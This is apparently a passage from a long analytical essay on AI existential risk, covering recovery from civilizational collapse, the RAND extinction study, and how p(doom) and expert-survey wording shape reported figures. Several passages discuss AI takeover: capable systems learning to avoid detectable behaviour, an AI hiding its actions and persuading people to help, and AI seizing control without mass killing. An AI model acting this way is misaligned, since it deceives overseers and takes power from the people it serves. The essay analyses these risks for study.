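People's response to the accident could also make the loss permanent. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and possibly global bans on some automated systems. He thinks such measures could well be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but they could also lead to the stagnation and dictatorship cases. Carlsmith gives nuclear power as an example of where the response to accidents may have gone too far. High-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in its use in countries such as the United States, and he considers those reductions plausibly harmful on balance.

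A decline in one technology in some countries falls far short of a permanent worldwide ban. Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that warnings will stop people from deploying dangerous AI systems. Developers may correct the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. More capable systems may learn to avoid behaviour that people would detect. Some developers will think the risk is small or accept it for profit or power, which pressures cautious competitors to follow. He compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem.

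If competition makes dangerous systems hard to ban, it would also make a voluntary ban on advanced technology hard to maintain for a century, let alone forever. The stagnation case would then require either survivors who could not rebuild or an authority that could enforce the ban everywhere. That authority would be much like the one in the dictatorship case.

For the accident to lead to permanent world dictatorship, governments would have to grant emergency powers to a single authority, which would then have to keep them after the emergency, extend them to every country, and prevent all later revolt and reform. If each of these four steps had a one in five chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 1 in 625. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a frightened public is not enough to make this outcome likely.

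Survivors might also lose control to AI systems that do not seek it. In the collapse case, the 830 million survivors would include few engineers, doctors and administrators, and might hand much of the work to any AI systems still running. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation as disempowerment while people can still change the systems' objectives or take decisions back. The loss of control would become permanent only if people no longer had any realistic way to do either, and a catastrophe could bring that about sooner.

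It is less clear whether this definition of disempowerment covers the dictatorship case, in which a few humans keep all the influence. The definition requires a loss suffered by humanity, but leaves open how influence must be shared among people.

### Adding a person who wants power

A power-seeking human could resist recovery in a way that a reckless agent does not. Suppose an AI system is extremely capable but forms no strategy of its own, and one person directs it to control infrastructure, manipulate public information and eliminate opponents. One objection is that people have recovered from other tyrannies, so this might be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A possible reply is that everyone except the ruler and a few collaborators would permanently lose the ability to shape the future. The ruler might also decide to kill the people excluded from power.

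The outcome described in the reply would be existential on most of the broader definitions if it lasted and the ruler governed badly, but the reply assumes that it would last. A human ruler grows old and depends on collaborators, who may want power themselves. Rivals might copy or steal the AI system. To make the regime permanent, the ruler would need an unbroken line of loyal successors or an AI system that enforced the ruler's wishes indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could do this. Killing everyone else would be permanent, but most rulers find subjects useful, so the ruler would need a reason to do it.

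The reply also changes the kind of disaster under discussion. The human now actively prevents recovery, as the power-seeking AI does in Carlsmith's argument. The reply gives no reason to think that a reckless accident would be existential without such a person.

It could still explain what happens after an accident. In the dictatorship case, an ambitious official might use the emergency to take control and then use AI to keep it. Carlsmith's fifth premise would not cover this outcome, because no AI system has sought power.

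### Weakness when the next threat comes

The survivors of the 10 per cent case might rebuild their cities and industries but still be less able to deal with an engineered pandemic or a nuclear crisis. Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the fighting, but the war could lead governments to use weapons of mass destruction or to develop worse ones.

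*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea to AI systems well below human-level general intelligence. It focuses mainly on the ordinary effects of these systems, not on a single disaster. For example, if the United States and China each fear that the other will lead in AI, they may cooperate less, take fewer precautions and spend more on autonomous weapons. The fear could raise the risk of war even if neither country's lead would be harmful in itself. The paper also discusses the growing use of AI for surveillance, which could help the authority in the dictatorship case keep its emergency powers.

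In their account, AI only contributes to an existential catastrophe that comes from some other source, such as nuclear war. This makes their hypothesis easier to believe than a direct path from today's AI to extinction, but also harder to measure. They do not try to work out whether AI raises existential risk on balance, since AI could also help people respond to other dangers.

An accident can be a risk factor in the same way. Suppose the chance of a later existential catastrophe is 5 per cent without the 10 per cent case and 8 per cent after it, because the accident leaves governments with less trust in each other and less money for public health. The accident has then added 3 percentage points to the risk. It could also lower the risk if it made governments more careful. On Ord's definition, only the later event, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe.

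Under an expected-value definition, the extra risk is part of the accident's harm. If a later catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the accident here reduces expected value by about 3 per cent. To cross Greaves's 50 per cent threshold through extra risk alone, it would have to raise the later risk from 5 per cent to more than 52.5 per cent.

The example also shows how the equation for existential risk can mislead. P(E | C) is 8 per cent here, but 5 of those 8 percentage points were there before the accident. Sienicki and Sienicki say one must show how a catastrophe contributed to a permanent outcome, not only that both occurred. The person who gave a 20 per cent chance of permanence may therefore have been thinking partly of dangers unrelated to AI.

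### Decisive and accumulative risk

A disaster could also cause a permanent loss if earlier ones had already weakened society. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until some further event triggers an unrecoverable collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses from automation, which people often treat as social problems separate from existential risk.

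Under the decisive hypothesis, the first disaster is itself the existential catastrophe, whereas under the accumulative hypothesis the catastrophe is a later collapse caused by earlier disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks a modest shock could trigger that collapse once economies, political institutions and public trust are fragile enough.

Kasirzadeh cites Ord as an example of the decisive view because Ord calls an existential catastrophe "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. But Ord also says the catastrophe happens at the point of no return, and a slow decline can have such a point too. In the accumulative story, that point would come no later than when the collapse became irreversible. The two accounts therefore differ more on how an existential catastrophe is likely to happen than on what one is.

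The 10 per cent case doesn't fit either hypothesis exactly. It is abrupt and enormous, but recoverable, so it is not decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense, and 830 million deaths are too many to fit easily under disruptions of lower severity. It could still be one of the shocks that weaken society, especially if developers kept deploying similar agents and the accident happened again before people had recovered. In a society that was already close to breaking down, an accident with the same initial death toll could trigger the final collapse. Kasirzadeh does not set a threshold for how close that must be, so an observer cannot yet use the hypothesis to tell which kind of accident has just happened.

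## Evidence on whether humanity would recover

An accident that brought down a weakened society would be an existential catastrophe on the broad definitions unless the survivors could rebuild. Nobody has seen a global industrial civilization collapse, so the little evidence there is comes from smaller disasters, rough calculations and expert opinion. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview with a researcher who may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, notes that no university has a department for it. Yet according to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, views on the odds of recovery seem to influence whether large and growing amounts of money go to work on collapse.

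"Recovery" can mean several things. The survivors must first avoid dying out. They or their descendants then need farming, states and industry, and on Bostrom's 2013 definition they must eventually reach technological maturity. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable future.

### Recoveries from past disasters

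The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europe's population, according to Rodriguez. Even the low figure is more than twice the death rate in the 10 per cent case. Europe kept its farms, towns and states, and some historians think the survivors had up to twice the resources they had before. Gregory Clark compared wages, land rents and returns on capital before and after the plague and found that the gains disappeared within a century.

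*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) reviews archaeological work by Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon data from 16 earlier studies covering the last 30,000 years. They treated more dated remains as a sign of more people, fitted a long-term population trend, and measured how far and for how long each population fell below it. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Populations that had suffered more frequent declines recovered faster. Jehn infers that modern civilization, which has little experience of such declines, might recover more slowly.

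He then estimates how long it would take to climb from hunting and gathering back to a modern economy.

| Stage | Main evidence | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | Radiocarbon data and the archaeology of the Near East | 2,000 years |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 23 regional histories from Seshat, a historical database | 2,500 years |
| Pre-industrial state to industrial economy | Share of workers in agriculture since 1300 | 500 years |

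The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This is Jehn's own rough estimate, since no single society provides the whole sequence. It assumes good conditions and does not account for how likely each stage is. The middle stage has the most direct evidence, because Wand and Hoyer measured the growth of social complexity in each region and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it well. Jehn considers this stage fairly likely, because it happened independently in several parts of the world. He is less confident about the other two, since humans lived without farming for most of the past 200,000 years and industrialization arguably began only once.

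Past recoveries are weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse, partly because the people recovering could get help from elsewhere. China cut the share of its workforce in agriculture from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it used technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialized, and there would be no such countries after a global collapse.

Earlier economies were also simpler. Most medieval Europeans could still grow food if long-distance trade stopped, whereas a modern city depends on electricity, fuel and distant farms. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity makes a society fragile enough to pose a catastrophic or even existential risk. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working, but she could not find a written source for the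 figure.

The historical evidence is also subject to survivorship bias. We see an unbroken record of human survival partly because nobody would be left to study the record if a past disaster had killed everyone. Many individual societies did collapse and never recover, while people elsewhere survived.

### Whether the survivors would stay alive

Rodriguez (2020) examines three hypothetical catastrophes to assess whether the collapse of civilization would kill off the survivors within a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months.

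| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The collapse case has about as many survivors as her 90 per cent scenario but does not include severe climate change, so its survivors should have better chances.

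Her argument relies on a "grace period" in which people live on supplies left over from before the catastrophe, including food, tools, medicines and fuel. She calculates that these would last a population in the billions only several months to a year, but might last a smaller one up to a decade or more. She expects violent competition until the number of survivors falls to what the supplies can support. Researchers have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but she doubts that this would hold if nobody could expect help.

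When the supplies ran out, the survivors would need to feed themselves. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support around 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to about 3 billion people with advanced subsistence farming and a mostly vegetarian diet. The 830 million survivors of the collapse case are far too many to live by hunting and gathering, but well within the limit for farming. Many of them could therefore still die after the accident was over, depending on how many could farm.

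Modern people may be bad at feeding themselves in the wild. Over a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit, and European explorers also died in Florida, where conditions are much milder. Rodriguez answers that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. In her mildest scenario, half of them die. If only a tenth of the rest could carry on farming, more than 50 million people could still feed themselves.

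Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the Earth with enough genetic diversity would take at least 100 to 1,000 people. She notes that falling below this minimum would not make extinction certain, since today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The hypothetical accident that leaves 8,300 people alive is near the lower end of that range, and it is hard to classify under an extinction-only definition.

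Rodriguez is more confident that humanity would survive if more people were left, because many isolated groups would all have to die out. If 8 million people survive in 800 independent groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45 per cent, but she finds it implausible that groups of that size would each face such a high risk. She acknowledges that a threat shared by many groups would raise these chances, though she argues that real disasters affect regions unevenly.

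She also acknowledges that some of her conclusions rest on little research. She spent five to ten hours on how people would survive without critical systems, and one to two hours on conflict, using academic literature, interviews and speculation. She calls the sources for her estimate of leftover supplies "particularly poor". She makes a good case that killing the last few million people would be difficult, but her probabilities are one researcher's judgement.

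### Whether AI could kill everyone

The catastrophes Rodriguez considers end and leave the survivors to cope, but an AI system might go on causing harm. In 2025, RAND, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarizes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try.

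They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors because people are so numerous and widely spread. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI system would also need some way to reach communities that isolated themselves. They thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but that a deliberate and far more extreme alteration of the atmosphere might.

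Vermeer lists four things that an AI system would need in order to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human support once society began to collapse.

Vermeer writes that "none of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident". If he is right, a reckless agent is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, because it lacks the first of the four and has no reason to acquire the others for that purpose. This supports treating the 10 per cent and collapse cases as disasters with survivors. The argument covers only extinction, because his team deliberately left out global catastrophes and societal collapse.

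The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI system need not be limited to three known methods. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion about what AI could do, because finding no accidental route to extinction among three kinds of threat does not rule out all such routes.

The group's other objection is that an AI system could take control without killing many people. Its example is the Netherlands in 1940, a country of 9 million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, a system could bring about extinction slowly and by any means. This objection matters for power-seeking AI, but no system in the four invented cases seeks control or tries to keep it.

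The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Axios adds that some recent agents have acted in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

### Whether they would rebuild industry

In a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considered whether humanity would recover after surviving a catastrophe. She published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it are likely to be substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming difficult for many thousands of years.

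In the draft, Rodriguez assumes a severe setback in which people lose both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so she expects it to return quickly if the climate is stable. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so it is much harder to judge whether industry would return. Some scholars think growing markets were enough to start it, and that ancient Rome or Song dynasty China could have industrialized with better luck. Others think it also required plentiful natural resources, or an unusual combination of cheap energy, high wages, institutions and a culture of innovation.

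Rodriguez's best guess is that moving from farming to industry takes 10,000 years on average, and her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years. She then estimates how the remains of our civilization would change that time the second time around.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
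| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these estimates together gives a recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process. That reduces the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years on her best guess, and to between 1,000 and 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Much of the acceleration comes from surviving institutions and values, the estimate she calls "very speculative". Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so a second industrial revolution could take longer to arrive than the first did.

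To get a chance of recovery, she compares the wait with the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. Let *p* be the yearly chance of natural extinction and *T* the average number of years until recovery. If the chances of extinction and recovery both stay constant over time, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 ÷ (1 + *pT*)

Her published results roughly fit this formula. With *p* at 1 in 870,000, a figure based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is between 97 and 99.99 per cent for the shortened waits. With *p* at 1 in 14,000, a very cautious upper limit based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the chance is 32 per cent for the longest of those waits. If farming and industry took as long to return as they took to appear the first time, about 300,000 years, the chance would be 4.5 per cent.

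If natural extinction is as rare as the first figure implies, a wait of several thousand years barely lowers the chance of recovery, which would be 99.4 per cent with Jehn's 5,000 years. The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes industry will return if people wait long enough. It leaves out the possibility that exhausted resources or a damaged climate make industry impossible, as well as wars and other disasters that people cause.

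Someone who thought there was an even chance that industry could never return would have to halve the estimated chance of recovery, to no more than 50 per cent. Under an expected-value definition, that would change whether the collapse case counts as an existential catastrophe. If a recovered future keeps 90 per cent of its former value and a future without recovery is worth nothing, a 97 per cent chance of recovery means an expected loss of 13 per cent. Halving that chance raises the expected loss to 56 per cent, which is enough for an existential catastrophe at Greaves's lower threshold.

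Other optimistic writers provide limited independent support because their work is connected to Rodriguez's. MacAskill, who argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that recovery is likely, advised Rodriguez on the project. Her draft draws heavily on research by Haydn Belfield, who published a chapter on collapse and recovery in 2023. She says other researchers had built on her draft before she published it. If these writers reach similar conclusions, it may be because they share the same assumptions.

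### Knowledge, fuel and population

Rodriguez thinks books are the great advantage survivors would have over earlier societies. There are about 2.6 million libraries in the world, including roughly 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. Survivors could use them to relearn crop rotation, hygiene and basic physics without repeating the original discoveries.

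After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the records of civilization and burying copies around the country in case they were lost. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they expected enough libraries in university towns to survive.

People can still lose a skill with good examples in front of them. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans and did not recover the ability until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Some islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave their island. Small populations are more likely to lose skills because most pupils learn a skill slightly less well than their teacher, and a small population has few exceptional pupils to make up for it. Rodriguez expects survivors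 to lose much of the practical knowledge that books do not convey well, such as how to perform surgery.

Scavenging could save survivors a great deal of work. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but survivors could take one from an old machine and use it to make more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. This shows that the technique works, but survivors of a collapse would also have to find food while they rebuilt.

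A shortage of accessible fuel is the most common reason for doubting that industry could return. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that humanity has used up its one-time supply of easily accessible fossil fuels, so a new civilization could not industrialize in the same way. Rodriguez counters that in 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could reach such coal without advanced technology, and charcoal from wood could replace some of it.

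The mine's measured output does not settle the dispute, because survivors might live on another continent, and the later a collapse happens, the less coal the mine will hold. The essay also does not show that coal is indispensable, and its author does not know whether charcoal would be enough. Metals are a smaller problem because, as Jehn notes, earlier generations have already refined large amounts that survivors could melt down.

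Newer work on population gives another reason for pessimism about recovery. The essay reports that Geruso and Spears, and Alexandrie and Eden, reject the assumption that a reduced population would automatically grow back. Rapid population growth is not a law, although people have become used to it over the last few centuries. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on population, because fewer people produce fewer new ideas.

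If the population of 830 million survivors in the collapse case grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach 8.3 billion again in about 230 years. Having enough food would not guarantee that growth. Rodriguez assumes that better hygiene and medicine would make the population grow faster than it did in early history. One reader replies that people might have too few children to replace themselves, as in many rich countries today. Birth rates after a collapse might be very different from those in rich countries now, so there is little direct evidence for either view.

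Rodriguez thinks permanent rejection of technology, one version of the stagnation case, is less likely. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods, but she struggles to think of any technology that every country has given up without a substitute. Even the international ban on blinding lasers allows lasers that blind people temporarily. She adds that enforcing a worldwide ban would probably require advanced weapons and surveillance.

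### What changes when AI causes the collapse

Rodriguez's estimates depend on what kind of damage the survivors face, and AI could cause several kinds. An agent that disabled power stations through their software might leave buildings, mines and libraries intact, which would make rebuilding easier than after a nuclear war. A war or pathogen release would leave the same damage whether or not an AI agent caused it. There is no record of AI causing a collapse, so what follows relies on argument rather than data.

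Collapse might stop the AI agent, because computers need electricity and human maintenance. Many systems would therefore not meet Vermeer's fourth requirement, the ability to carry on without humans. Losing power and maintenance would also shut down AI systems that could have helped survivors run hospitals or design simple machines. If some systems kept working, people would have to decide whether to trust them after the disaster.

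Rodriguez's confidence depends partly on disasters leaving some regions much better off than others. Heavy use of AI before the accident could also reduce that variation, because a fault in one widely used system could make the regions that depend on it fail together. Subsistence farmers would be less exposed, so this dependence is a stronger reason to fear collapse than extinction.

AI models might preserve knowledge that books do not. A model on a laptop could explain how to repair a generator and answer questions about the user's particular generator. But unlike a book, which only has to be kept dry, the laptop would need power and would eventually break. Survivors would probably take a long time to relearn how to make computer chips. People might also have lost skills by depending on AI, and that loss could outweigh whatever the models preserved.

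Governments can prepare for some of this. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that national AI strategy should treat resilience and risk management as core parts. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions may be responsible for both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one. A disaster that destroyed those institutions would remove both protections.

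A society that rebuilt would eventually be able to build dangerous AI again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the question of whether developing benign AI once would be strong evidence that a rebuilt society would manage it a second time. After an AI disaster, however, the only precedent would be a failure. The survivors' descendants might learn from it, or might have forgotten the details by the time they needed them.

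Rodriguez thinks there may be enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to rebuild many times. If resources allowed three attempts and each had an even chance of ending in another AI collapse, there would be a one in eight chance that all three failed.

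## Public statements and surveys: how answers change with the wording

Two people who agree about the survivors' chances of rebuilding can still give very different figures for the risk of "existential catastrophe" or "doom", because they use those words for different outcomes. Others give the same figure but expect very different futures. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a test for whether an argument is only about words. The parties try to restate their claims without the disputed word. The argument was about more than the word if they still disagree about a restated claim that was part of it, and was usually only about the word if they can find no such claim.

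Suppose two people argue about whether the accident in the 10 per cent case is an existential catastrophe. When they describe the accident without that phrase, both say that 830 million people die, that governments and industry keep working, and that nothing prevents a full recovery. If one of them used the phrase only to mean that no disaster has ever killed so many people, they have nothing left to argue about. In the collapse case, they might discover that one expects the survivors to rebuild and the other doesn't, which is a disagreement about facts. In the stagnation case, they might agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a billion years of contented farming would be a tragic waste, which is a disagreement about values that rewording won't settle.

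People in a conversation can ask each other what they mean, but readers of a public statement or survey result usually can't ask the signatories or respondents.

### Warnings of extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. The statement, which Field quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and names pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

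Most readers will take "extinction" to mean that every human dies, but the statement gives no definition, probability or date. Someone who thought AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone this century could sign it, and so could someone who put the chance at one half within ten years. Someone who mainly feared a disaster with survivors might have signed too, since most pandemics and nuclear wars would also leave survivors. The signatures show that these people wanted the world to treat the danger as a priority, but not how they would classify the collapse case.

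Individual warnings in September 2026 were more specific. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), agreed. The table combines figures from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania), and NDTV.

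| Person | Chance that AI causes human extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | More than 10 per cent | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving (formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | About 50 per cent | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams (OpenAI) | 70 per cent, as reported | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | At least 10 per cent | None stated | None stated |
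| Geoffrey Hinton (Nobel laureate) | 10 per cent | Potentially within a decade | None stated |

These people are all talking about extinction, but we still can't rank them by how worried they are. Williams's figure assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10 per cent, his overall figure would be 40 per cent, below Irving's. Irving's figure may cover centuries.

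News reports can also change the wording of a prediction. The Los Angeles Times article reports Hubinger's estimate as a chance of extinction "within the next decade", but its summary has "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Irreversible loss of control would be an existential catastrophe on most of the broader definitions, but it could leave everybody alive. A reader who saw only the headline would think that Christiano had warned of extinction.

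### The meanings of p(doom)

The informal term p(doom) causes more confusion than "extinction" does because it has no plain meaning. Field treats it as the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. They probably disagree about facts, but people who expect exactly the same future could give answers nearly as far apart if they use the term to mean different things.

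If AI systems took over almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies reachable from Earth but left humanity to live comfortably in the solar system, many people would not call this doom. It can still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, the permanent and drastic loss of potential, because humanity would keep only a tiny part of what it might have had. A person could therefore put p(doom) at 20 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 90 per cent or more without contradiction. At least 70 of the remaining 80 percentage points would then be futures in which humanity had permanently lost nearly everything beyond the solar system, but anyone who heard only the first figure would probably assume that all 80 were good futures.

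One objection to the broad meaning of "existential catastrophe" is that ordinary speakers never meant it to include lost galaxies. Most people judge the future against what they have now, so they fear death and oppression much more than they regret an expansion into space that never happens. They find it absurd to put a comfortable life in one solar system in the same category as everyone's violent death. Defenders of the broad meaning answer that humanity is the only intelligent species we know of, so it can reasonably count on the resources of other galaxies unless it gives them away. They also think a technical term is useful because it reminds people of a loss they would otherwise ignore.

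The defenders' claim about resources is open to doubt, because without advanced AI humanity might never settle other galaxies. Another disaster might come first, or the journey might not be worth making. In that case, an AI takeover would deprive humanity of much less than the defenders assume. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe also depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, which can include AI systems, so a universe that AI systems settled and used well might not be a loss of potential. That seems more likely if those systems cared enough about people to leave them the solar system.

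Even someone who accepts that losing the galaxies is a real loss might not call it drastic. A future with one per cent of the best possible value could still be better than anything in human history, and some people would call a loss a catastrophe only if it exceeded 99.999 per cent of that value. The argument establishes that we can infer little about the chance of an existential catastrophe from a low p(doom) until the speaker explains both terms. That the chance is 90 per cent is a separate claim about what AI systems will do, which the argument doesn't establish.

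A person's p(doom) could also be higher than their estimate of existential risk, if they use "doom" more broadly than "existential catastrophe". Some people use "existential" only for everyone's death and "doom" for any bad future, including one in which people survive. Others would count a global catastrophe as doom, and writers sometimes define a global catastrophe as the death of 10 per cent of the population. On that usage, a disaster that killed 10 per cent of people would be doom but not an existential catastrophe.

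When people define a word differently, their apparent disagreement can hide a real one. Suppose Anna puts p(doom) at 90 per cent, meaning that humanity permanently loses control, and Ben puts it at 5 per cent, meaning that AI kills everyone. When they describe the outcomes without using the word "doom", they find that both expect humanity to lose control and both think mass killing unlikely. But Ben thinks what AI can provide is worth the loss of control and Anna doesn't, and they should have been arguing about that instead of the probability of doom.

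Christiano showed how much the wording can change one person's answer when he published separate estimates in 2023. Three of them were:

- 20 per cent that most humans die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete;
- 22 per cent that AI takes over, soon after that point or later;
- 46 per cent that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years.

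A journalist could have defended reporting Christiano's p(doom) as either 20 or 46 per cent. The difference, 26 percentage points, is the minimum probability his estimates imply for futures that are irreversibly worse although most people survive the ten years, as in the dictatorship case. The probability would be higher if some futures with mass death were not irreversible failures. The collapse case meets the condition in the first estimate, because 90 per cent of people die, but it meets the condition in the third only if the survivors never recover. The 10 per cent case meets none of the three conditions.

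### How AI Impacts worded its questions

The best-known figures on AI researchers' beliefs come from AI Impacts, a research organization that has surveyed them four times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the first two surveys, in 2016 and 2022, which covered people who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the organization wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, paid participants $50 each, and received 2,778 responses.

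AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording of three questions from the 2023 survey. Each asks for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey software assigned each respondent one of the three at random.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5 per cent |
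| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10 per cent |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 5 per cent |

In the first two versions, the median was higher for extinction from losing control of AI systems than for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have made the groups similar, and the same pattern appeared in 2022, so chance is not a very good explanation. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine, and people tend to overrate the probability of things they can easily imagine. Respondents also like round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

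In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. A newspaper could therefore report either that most researchers thought the risk was that high or that most did not.

A reporter can also choose between the median and the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the first version, which 1,321 people answered. The mean is over three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. Neither number represents an opinion shared across the profession.

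### The latest results

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues, and about 10 per cent replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the first version of the extinction question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. For all three versions combined, which drew 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2 per cent. Of the respondents in this combined group, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

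The median on the first version doubled in a year, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. This would be expected if a modest number of people near the middle had moved from one round number to the next. The answers remained far apart. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

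Wording had an even larger effect on a question with no moral content. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this by 2042. For the question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2098. The answers were 56 years apart, although the two events sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure why.

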